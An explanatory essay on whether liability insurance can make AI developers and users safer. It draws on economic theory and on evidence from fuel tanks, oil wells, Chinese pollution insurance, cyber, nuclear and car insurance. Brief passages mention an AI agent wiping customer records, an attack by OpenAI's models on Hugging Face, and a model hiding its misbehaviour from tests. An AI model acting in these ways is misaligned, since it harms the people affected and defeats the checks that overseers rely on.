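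A deductible also helps. If the premium depended only on revenue, a $10 billion deductible would restore the firm's $50 million incentive to take care, but it would leave the firm uninsured for the first $10 billion of any loss. Parra and Winter explain that a deductible is the best arrangement when care affects the chance of an accident but not its size. When care affects only the size, the insurer should cover small losses in full and leave the firm to bear part of larger ones. This is hard to arrange for a catastrophe because the firm may have no money left to pay its share.

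### Firms that can't pay what they owe

The firm in the example is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay the full damages it could owe and so has too little reason to avoid them. The economist Steven Shavell did much of the research on this problem, which is the standard reason for requiring firms to buy liability insurance. The premium makes them pay for a possible disaster in advance, while they still have the money.

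If insurance were voluntary, the firm wouldn't buy full cover. The policy would cost $500 million a year, or $250 million if the firm also spent $150 million on safety, and would protect the firm from an expected loss of only $100 million. A smaller policy would be no better, because by Parra and Winter's formula the firm would need more than $40 billion of cover to have any money left after the disaster. They show that a buyer in this position insures fully against losses up to a certain size and not at all against larger ones.

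A government could require the firm to buy insurance or to hold more assets. Trout reports that theoretical results conflict on which to choose. Asset requirements may work better when firms mainly control the chance of an accident, and insurance when they mainly control how bad it is.

Judgment-proof firms are somewhat more careful than the example implies. One reason, which Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard, is that a firm facing bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money it would have lost anyway. For a rare disaster the effect is small. In the example, it lowers the firm's cost of spending the $150 million by less than $1 million.

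The more important complication is that owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If this firm's owners expected another $20 billion in profits, halving the risk would be worth $150 million to them, just enough to cover the cost. Trout draws here on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that mainly fear ruinous damages can even be too careful, while those that mainly fear commercial failure take less care than their assets alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second group, because they seem more likely to fail by falling behind competitors than by causing a catastrophic accident.

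### The case for regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard instead of creating it. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits from every claim that the policyholder avoids.
2. Insurers compete on price, so they can win customers by finding precautions that cost less than they save in claims.
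3. Insurers have data on many accidents, so they often know better than their policyholders which precautions work.
4. Insurers can change what policyholders do, and they lose money if they misjudge the risk.

They conclude that insurers can reduce harm, and in some areas do so better than government agencies or courts, which don't lose money from their mistakes in the same way.

A company knows which precautions it has taken, but it may not know how much each one reduces its risk or whether it is worth the cost. An insurer can put a price on a precaution by offering a discount for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage over a regulator, who usually has to require a precaution of everyone or of no one. With a discount, the companies that can adopt the precaution cheaply will do so, and the others will pay the higher premium.

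Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers influence policyholders: pricing, deciding whom to cover, designing contracts, managing claims, advising on safety, funding research and education, and dealing with public regulators. Insurers can save money on some of these. For example, instead of verifying every application in advance, an insurer can investigate only the applications of policyholders who later make a claim. The prospect of losing their cover gives all policyholders a reason to answer truthfully.

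Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with regulators. But an insurer could inspect factories better than any government agency and still leave them more dangerous than if they were uninsured, because the precautions it demands may only offset the carelessness its cover encourages. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made this objection in 2022. According to Trout, they also argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance, not a safety tool. The $10 billion deductible in the example supports them, since it only restores the incentive the firm had without insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour.

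Insurers may not want less risk either. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers can profit from a more dangerous world, because people then buy more insurance. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, for example, they help fund further attacks, which increases demand for their policies. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this. An individual insurer still gains by preventing claims on the policies it has already sold, so the worry applies mainly to what insurers do together, such as lobbying.

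Abraham and Schwarcz are probably right about firms that were careful enough to begin with. Insurance can improve only on firms that weren't.

### Trout's two-step test

Trout turns this dispute into a test by first identifying what makes firms in an industry less careful than they should be, then asking whether insurers could correct it without creating more moral hazard than they remove. Any reduction in harm that remains is the *net regulatory effect*.

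Besides insolvency, possible causes of too little care include the hope of a government rescue, managers who expect to have moved on before a rare disaster happens, and optimism. Suppose a firm could pay the full $50 billion, but its managers put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of the correct 1%. They would think halving that chance was worth $25 million. An insurer with the right estimate would cut their premium by $250 million for halving it, which would persuade them to spend the $150 million. But they would also think a $500 million premium far too high for a risk they value at $50 million, so they wouldn't buy the policy unless they had to.

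This assumes that insurers judge rare disasters better than managers do. Trout gives some reasons to think so, including European rules that require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. But Trout concedes that insurers have very little data on AI accidents.

Insurers are less able to correct the effects of a race between developers. An accurate premium only replaces damages that a solvent firm already expected to pay, so a firm willing to bear that expense to get ahead would still do so. An insurer can do more by refusing to cover any developer that falls below a minimum standard, since it has no stake in which policyholder wins.

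The second step depends on the insurer and the risk. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers have difficulty with harm that emerges decades later, because the firm responsible may no longer exist, and with crime, because attackers change their methods.

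Among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, Trout concluded that insolvency distorts incentives less than competition, underfunded safety research, the industry's shared reputation and overconfidence do. This surprised Trout, who had previously argued, as Weil did, that insolvency was the main distortion. Trout tested whether each company could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, several start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors.

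The $20 billion figure reflects what insurers can pay and doesn't measure how much harm AI could do. A company with $300 billion would be judgment-proof against a $1 trillion catastrophe, and $20 billion of insurance would increase the amount it had at stake by only 7%. The finding is therefore better evidence that insurance can't do much about the insolvency of the largest companies than that those companies could pay for any disaster. Trout finished this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

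### What an insurer gains by covering many firms

An insurer may have a reason to pay for safety measures that benefit several of its policyholders at once. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.

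Suppose fireproofing a house costs $300 a year and reduces expected fire damage by $200 to the house itself and by $20 to each of nine neighbours. The owner wouldn't pay $300 to save $200. An insurer covering all ten houses would save $380, so it could offer the owner a $300 discount and still gain $80. An insurer covering the owner and only four neighbours would save $280, which is less than the discount.

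Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem, *interdependent security*, in which one firm's precautions are worth less if others are careless. Imagine several firms with linked computer networks. Each has a 10% chance a year of a direct intrusion that does $100 million of damage, and a $7 million defence would prevent it. If all the other firms have the defence, it saves the firm $10 million on average, so the firm buys it. If none of them do, there might be a 40% chance that an intruder gets in through another firm's network anyway. Assuming a second intrusion does no further damage, the defence then helps only in the other 60% of cases, so it is worth $6 million and the firm doesn't buy it.

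The firms could all remain undefended, even though each would be much better off if they all paid the $7 million. An insurer covering the whole group could solve this by making the defence a condition of cover.

Competition among insurers weakens these incentives. If a rival insures the nine neighbours, that rival keeps the $180 saved on their houses, and the first insurer can no longer afford the $300 discount. Similarly, if ten developers each had a different insurer, a shared research project might not benefit any one insurer enough to justify paying for it alone.

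An insurer that pays to make a firm safer can also lose that firm's business. Trout, citing Abraham and Schwarcz, points out that a competitor can then offer the firm a lower premium because it did not bear the cost. The firm might even decide that it no longer needs insurance, unless the law requires it.

This conflicts with Ben-Shahar and Logue's premise that competition makes insurers look for better precautions, though both can be true of different precautions. Competition rewards an insurer for finding a precaution that quickly reduces a single customer's claims, such as a better lock. But it discourages spending on research that takes years to produce results and helps everyone, which is the part of AI safety that developers are most likely to neglect.

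### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took too little care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Negligence can give a firm that can't pay in full a stronger motive to take care than strict liability does. If the courts regard the $150 million of safety spending in the example as reasonable care, the uninsured firm escapes liability altogether by spending it, which is worth 1% of its $10 billion, or $100 million. Under strict liability the gain is only $50 million, because the firm would still be liable if the disaster happened. Both gains are less than $150 million, so this firm wouldn't spend the money under either rule, but a firm with $16 billion would spend it under negligence and not under strict liability.

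If a firm is fully insured under strict liability, its premium covers all the harm it is likely to cause, so the premium works like a tax on that harm. Even a premium based only on revenue discourages the firm from expanding a dangerous business, although it does nothing to make the business safer. Under negligence, a firm that spends the $150 million pays nothing for the remaining $250 million of expected harm each year, and neither the firm nor its insurer has a financial reason to reduce it.

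Under negligence rules, a monopoly insurer might even prefer safety standards to stay low. Trout explains that courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with normal practice in its industry. Suppose one insurer covers ten firms that all follow normal practice, and each causes $100 million of expected harm a year. Researchers could develop a technique that costs each firm $20 million a year and cuts its expected harm to $40 million. Under strict liability, the insurer would save $600 million a year in claims, so it would have a strong reason to fund the research. Under negligence, the insurer currently pays nothing for these accidents, but once the technique became normal practice, it would have to pay for accidents at any firm that was slow to adopt it.

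Such an insurer would help careless firms reach the existing standard but might oppose raising it. Trout presents this as a theoretical possibility and expects exceptions. For instance, the insurer might welcome a better standard if claims were already high or unpredictable.

A negligence rule also gives insurers more opportunity to save money through legal tactics instead of by making firms safer. They can dispute whether a firm was at fault, or advise it not to create records that would show it was. Trout therefore favours strict liability for certain AI catastrophes. That would end arguments about fault, but a victim would still have to prove that the firm's AI caused the harm.

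## Whether insurers have reduced harm in other industries

Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones is a poor way to measure how insurance affects safety, because firms that expect accidents have more reason to buy insurance. Kansas banks that joined a state deposit insurance scheme failed more often than banks that stayed out, but the economists who studied them couldn't tell whether insurance had made the banks reckless or reckless banks had joined. Laws that changed the insurance of a whole industry at once provide better evidence, but a study of such a law can test for what Trout calls a net regulatory effect only if the firms had no insurance before. If they switched from one kind of insurance to another, the study shows only which kind is better for safety.

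### Underground fuel tanks

Filling stations store fuel in underground tanks, and steel tanks rust and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s the US government required tank owners to prove that they could pay for a leak, by buying at least $1 million of insurance or joining a state fund. The state funds typically charged $100 per tank per year and paid for most clean-ups from a fuel tax. A station with rusting forty-year-old tanks paid the same as one with new fibreglass tanks, so neither had much reason to spend money preventing leaks.

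By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy commercial insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the two states, with Indiana as a further check, using 1990–2003 records of about 236,000 tanks.

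The commercial insurers charged according to risk. In 1997 one asked $825 a year to cover a new three-tank system with automatic monitoring and $3,800 for a bare-steel system from 1975 with no protection against rust. Another refused to insure the old system. A double-walled replacement tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic model but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, even with later savings discounted at 5% a year. State funds could have been strict in other ways, such as refusing to pay owners who had broken the technical rules. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that the funds didn't necessarily use this power, because cleaning up the site mattered more.

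| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect or remove old tanks. But the rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

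Michigan started with a higher leak rate than Illinois, though. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27% lower than that, which is still a large effect but means about 2,000 leaks were prevented, not 3,000.

Michigan's owners didn't achieve this by closing more stations, since the share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points there and 57 in Illinois. However, many Illinois stations with outdated tanks stayed open until the federal deadline and closed abruptly in 1999, while most of Michigan's had already closed or upgraded. Insured owners probably weren't hiding leaks to keep their premiums down either, because the penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day and anyone buying a station would normally test the soil first.

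Only Michigan changed its system, so something else that happened there after 1995 could explain part of the result. A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't compare insurance with no insurance. Michigan's insurers corrected carelessness that a state insurance fund had encouraged, and the stations might have been just as careful uninsured, though there is some reason to doubt it. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) points out that fines do little to deter small firms that lack the assets to pay them.

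### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Texas had that problem with its small oil companies. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to keep it from contaminating groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and a company can avoid the bill by going out of business, leaving the state with an *orphan well*. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only about a third of the fines it imposed on oil and gas producers, most often because the company no longer existed.

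*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies a 2001 law that required every producer to hold a bond. Earlier rules had let companies with a clean record pay $100 a year instead, and most did. Almost all the companies that now needed a bond bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the company left environmental damage behind.

Insurers usually charged 1% to 2.5% of these bonds' value a year, but a company with weak finances or a bad safety record could pay 15%, according to an earlier version of the research, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015). A company with ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, which would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

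Each company had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, so companies couldn't choose to delay. This let Boomhower compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal level of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share leaving rose from 17% the year before to 28% that year, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%.

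Environmental outcomes improved too. Companies leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 wells a month to about 3, and violations of water protection rules fell by around a quarter. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, shows that the improvement in violations came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Insurers seem to have both driven out bad companies and improved some of the others, since the companies that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed, and violations also fell among those that stayed.

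The result for blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, is less convincing. Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. But the small producers that together supplied a fifth of Texas's output had accounted for only about 40% of blowouts, so larger companies must have improved too, and the bond requirement seems to have had little effect on them. The fall also began when the legislature passed the law, nine months before anyone had to comply. Boomhower suggests that companies may have been improving their practices to get a cheaper bond, but something else probably contributed. The estimate based on Louisiana is also imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller.

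The evidence on orphan wells is better and comes close to comparing insurance with no insurance. However, a bond differs from ordinary insurance because the insurer can demand the money back from the company after paying the state. The company therefore remains responsible for the damage as long as it has any money, which leaves less room for moral hazard.

The bonds were also small. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging ten wells of average depth would cost about $66,000, but a company needed only a $25,000 bond. A company with 99 wells needed a $50,000 bond, though plugging them would cost about $650,000. Inside Climate News reports that Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and another 159,000 inactive wells whose owners could still go out of business. The law reduced the rate at which companies abandoned wells, but many would still save money by abandoning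 theirs.

### Pollution insurance in China

Evidence from China is less favourable to insurers. Chinese authorities introduced environmental liability insurance in stages, and *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding et al., 2022) compared changes at firms the insurance had reached with changes at firms it hadn't. The insurance significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat water pollution, as the theory of moral hazard predicts, whereas most studies of American firms have found the opposite. The reduction was smaller in regions where officials supervised firms strictly.

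Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied a mandate in Shenzhen that required electroplating firms and circuit board manufacturers to buy pollution insurance. They compared these firms with other industries in Shenzhen and with a neighbouring city that had no such requirement. The mandate reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%. But only about half the firms obeyed it, and within the two industries, the insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than the uninsured ones. They found suggestive evidence that the insured firms had become more careless, rather than having been more dangerous to begin with.

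A fall of 0.48 violations per firm, if it was a 72% drop, means the average went from about 0.67 to 0.19. If half the firms were insured, the insured ones would have averaged about 0.23 violations a year and the uninsured ones 0.14. Unless the uninsured firms had far fewer violations from the start, they improved at least as much as the insured firms, without paying any premiums. Cassidy and colleagues credit incentives from premiums for the overall improvement, but premiums can't be the whole explanation. Some firms may have reduced violations in the hope of getting a cheaper policy later. Others may have taken the mandate as a sign that inspectors would soon watch them more closely.

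The two Chinese studies could both be right, because a mandate could make an industry cleaner even if the policies make their holders more careless. If so, a government might get much of the benefit by threatening to require insurance, or by inspecting more factories. An AI insurance mandate could have the same mixed effects, and anyone who looked only at the industry's overall record would credit insurers with the whole improvement.

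### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems, so of these industries it has the most in common with AI. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have largely failed to reduce their customers' risk, and that AI insurers will probably do no better for many kinds of AI system.

Cyber insurers have usually relied on long questionnaires to assess an applicant's security. From the answers, they can learn that a company uses multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity as well as a password, but often not whether the company has set it up properly. Since insurers can't measure security well, they base most premiums on revenue or industry, so better security seldom lowers a company's premium. Insurers could inspect more closely, but brokers and clients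 dislike intrusive inspections and can switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

Insurers also struggle to find out which precautions work. They should be able to learn this from their own claims, but the lawyers they send to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help someone sue the company. Trout, who is much more optimistic about insurance, agrees that this happens and describes a worse version, in which lawyers prevent outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company. The company then doesn't learn how the attackers got in, though the insurer may save money on the lawsuit.

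In 2019 and 2020, poor information left insurers unprepared for a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Insurers had little data on ransomware attacks because companies had generally not been required to report them. Attackers also kept changing their methods.

Trout replies that insurers have since changed their methods too. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses rather than relying only on an annual questionnaire, sometimes with help from the cloud companies that host those systems. Insurers have also largely agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual devices for signs of an intruder. These changes answer much of Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about measurement, although they maintain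 that many insurers still use questionnaires because they don't want to annoy clients.

Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, with claims at a manageable share of premiums. This shows that insurers have learned to price the risk of their customers as a group, but it is weak evidence of better security. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $90 million in claims. If it doubles its premiums and its customers suffer the same attacks, claims fall from 90% of premiums to 45%, though the customers are no safer. Insurers can also lower this percentage by covering less or by turning away companies that attackers are likely to target.

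Cyber insurers have clearly become better at monitoring their customers, but it is plausible rather than proven that they have made them safer. Neither Schwarcz and Wolff's essay nor Trout's reply measures whether companies suffer fewer break-ins once their insurers scan them and require these precautions. The ideal study would follow companies before and after their insurers introduced the requirements, and compare them with similar companies whose insurers hadn't. It would need reliable records of attacks on both groups, which the lack of mandatory reporting has prevented. Schwarcz and Wolff expected a 2022 US law to make operators of critical infrastructure start reporting incidents in 2026, and they argue that the government could have required this twenty years earlier if it hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data.

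### Nuclear power

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, regards American nuclear power as a success for insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which several insurance companies run jointly, covers operators' liability to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own, covers damage to the plants themselves. Both have few customers and a lot of money at stake in each, so they can afford to hire engineers and inspect plants.

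The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, requires nuclear plant operators to buy liability insurance and makes all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance can pay. It also caps the industry's total liability. Since each operator would have to help pay for a disaster at another's plant, each has a reason to want the others to be careful, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up a body to inspect one another. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents because operators and their insurers, like a judgment-proof firm, don't pay for damage above it. The operators' mutual insurer makes up for some of this, because an accident bad enough to hurt the public would probably also wreck a very expensive reactor that the mutual insures.

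Nuclear insurers seem to have been good at judging risk. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one for every 20,000. For 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every 4 years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 by the government's. Only the insurers' estimate turned out to be of the right order of magnitude. The comparison is fair only if both were counting the same kind of incident, since an insurer may have to pay for accidents that a government engineer wouldn't regard as disasters. Even so, the comparison weakens the common objection that insurers can't price a risk without long experience of it.

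Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, and Trout credits a substantial share of the decline to insurers' inspections, safety ratings and accreditation of operators. This is hard to check because every commercial plant has had both insurance and a federal regulator, so there are no plants with only one of them for comparison. The timing of the decline doesn't help much either, because Three Mile Island gave the regulator, the insurers and the operators reasons to demand more of plants at the same time.

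The nuclear regulator probably deserves more credit for plant safety than insurers do. It decides whether a plant may be built, sets the rules for running it and can order it to shut down. Insurers had a strong financial reason to look for problems and may have noticed some that the regulator missed. But the government had already made carelessness very difficult, so we can learn little from nuclear power about what insurers would achieve without such regulation.

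### Car insurance and crash research

Car insurers have improved products made by companies they don't insure. As car ownership grew after the Second World War, they funded research into how well cars protect their occupants in a crash. The resulting safety ratings are a public good, and carmakers can use them to learn how to build safer cars.

Competition among insurers ought to discourage such spending, but less so when a few of them cover much of the market. Suppose a research programme costs $30 million and would save the whole industry $500 million in claims. An insurer with 15% of the market would save $75 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole programme itself. An insurer with 1% would save only $5 million, so in a market of a hundred such insurers, none would fund the programme alone. American car insurers share the cost of safety research through the Insurance Institute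 for Highway Safety.

Car insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. They could offer drivers a discount for buying cars with airbags, but they could do little about carmakers that didn't fit them. A legal requirement applied to every manufacturer, so insurers didn't have to persuade drivers one at a time. This is a counterexample to the worry that insurers would prefer weak safety standards. Car insurers pay when their customers crash, whether or not courts come to expect more of carmakers, so they had nothing to lose from a stricter rule.

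Trout says that insurers' work contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, seat belts, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine also saved many lives, and part of the fall came before insurers funded any crash research. Their record is good evidence that insurers will sometimes pay for research that helps everyone, but it doesn't show how many lives that research saved.

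### When insurance reduces harm

Insurers reduced harm most where they could verify that a customer had taken a precaution and where the precaution kept working. A double-walled tank is easy to verify, and rust does not adapt to it. A company can switch off a computer security control the week after an inspection, and a hacker who is blocked by one defence will try another. Insurers of both tanks and computer systems asked about precautions, but only the tank insurers could confidently give a discount for them. That discount was large enough to pay for the better tank.

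For insurance to reduce harm, customers also had to have been careless for a reason it could fix. Small Texas drillers could leave the state to deal with the damage they caused. When an insurer had to guarantee payment, they changed their behaviour or left the industry. Large drillers hardly changed, because they already had plenty to lose.

All of these insurers had help from government. Michigan and Texas made firms buy cover, and state inspectors looked for leaks and violations that owners would rather have hidden. Insurers were less effective where the government did less. Half of Shenzhen's firms ignored the mandate, Chinese firms with lax supervision cut back most on treating their pollution, and cyber insurers had to set prices without knowing how many attacks were happening. For research that benefits everyone, insurers also had to be large enough, or organised enough, to capture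 the savings.

Some uses of AI meet these conditions better than others. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cope well with crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent enough to count and hard to hide. They are much less hopeful about harm from chatbots and AI agents. For example, if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Trout answers that an insurer can at least test an AI system by attacking it, which is cheap and which nobody would try on a working nuclear reactor. Such tests help find common faults, but insurers would have to keep repeating them because developers change their models often, and even many tests could miss a rare fault.

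## Insurance for catastrophic AI harm

Most companies that use AI rely on insurance policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. If a company's AI agent wipes a customer's records, the insurer may have to pay under an ordinary liability or cyber policy, even though it never charged for that risk. Insurers call this *silent cover*. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is silent.

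Silent cover, in which a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, gives a company no incentive to use AI carefully, because the premium is the same either way. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies and others by selling separate cover for it, but neither offers much protection against a catastrophe.

### Exclusions and new policies

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to National Law Review, CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

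More than 60 groups of insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, sponsored the research. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted a clause that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage just because the person suing it alleged that it used AI.

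Many insurers that have filed exclusions aren't using them yet. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, for instance, adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has told reporters it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Courts haven't yet tested the new clauses.

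Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wants to stop AI exclusions from spreading. In October 2026 the head of its broking business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer did so. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

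Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so its view is unsurprising. Exclusions are less clearly bad for safety. They give a company more reason to prevent AI accidents than silent cover does, unless the company is judgment-proof. In that case, an exclusion may leave the company's victims with nothing.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think the warnings about silent cover are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about insuring AI to prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary accidents. Munich Re has insured the accuracy of AI models since 2018, and several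 start-ups now sell AI policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will offer one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027.

The limits on offer are small, though. Insurers that specialise in AI told reporters that the largest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens, perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. The table compares these limits with liabilities of $10 billion and $100 billion.

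| Cover | Limit | Share of $10bn | Share of $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25m | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Munich Re; Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50m | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, 2025 | $300m | 3% | 0.3% |

The specialists sell this kind of insurance, so they gain if AI companies worry about their liabilities. But Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which was not a catastrophe but came to five times OpenAI's reported cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

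Even where cover exists, it may not influence the company that caused the harm. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the London law firm Stewarts, considers an attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face. It concludes that the victim's cyber policy could well pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access no matter who or what is responsible. The developer's own cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover damage to someone else, and its professional liability policy would generally require the victim to allege that the developer itself had done something wrong. If only the victim's insurer pays, it will press the victim to improve its defences but have no influence over the developer unless it can sue to recover the money.

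### Why the worst harms are the hardest to insure

Ordinary insurance works because most policyholders don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the accidents are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $200 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and accidents happen only when a fault in that model affects all of them at once. The insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

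The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs to have $10 billion available instead of $200 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost of cover rises from $110 million a year to $600 million.

AI models could fail in this way because so few companies make them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Its authors include staff of AI insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper also notes that each provider offers several kinds of model, which may not fail together, and that most firms building on these models keep another provider's model as a backup. A backup helps more when a model stops working than when it keeps working but leaks customers' data.

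Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. This would make everyday AI insurance safer to sell, because insurers would not cover accidents that could affect every policyholder at once. A healthy market for everyday cover could therefore grow without insuring anyone against such accidents.

Insurers also have little history to learn from. Losses involving AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. The economist Martin Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits were growing by 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. But Eling warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and more reporting, according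 to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Old data also quickly becomes less useful as the models change.

Insurers can sometimes price a disaster that has no history. Trout looked at four kinds of catastrophe and found that insurers did fairly well with those they had thought about in advance, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with those they hadn't imagined. The latter included the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic, which governments didn't foresee either. AI could cause both kinds of disaster, and insurers can price, even poorly, only those that someone has described.

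These problems get worse as more of the harm falls on strangers. When a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the loss is small, the customer complains, and the insurer soon learns how often it happens. If a criminal used a model to help start an epidemic, the victims would all be harmed together, most of them would have no connection with the developer, and insurers would have no past cases from which to set the premium.

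### When nobody could pay

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. They regard disasters costing more than roughly $50 billion as almost uninsurable without government involvement. They estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

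A government could compensate people after many disasters that would bankrupt every insurer. But if a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could make a claim, however much capital was available to pay it. Insurance can reduce the risk of such a catastrophe only indirectly, by encouraging precautions that also prevent smaller disasters. Protecting a model from theft might help prevent both. But a test that catches clumsy misbehaviour might prevent many small accidents and still miss a model that hides what it is doing.

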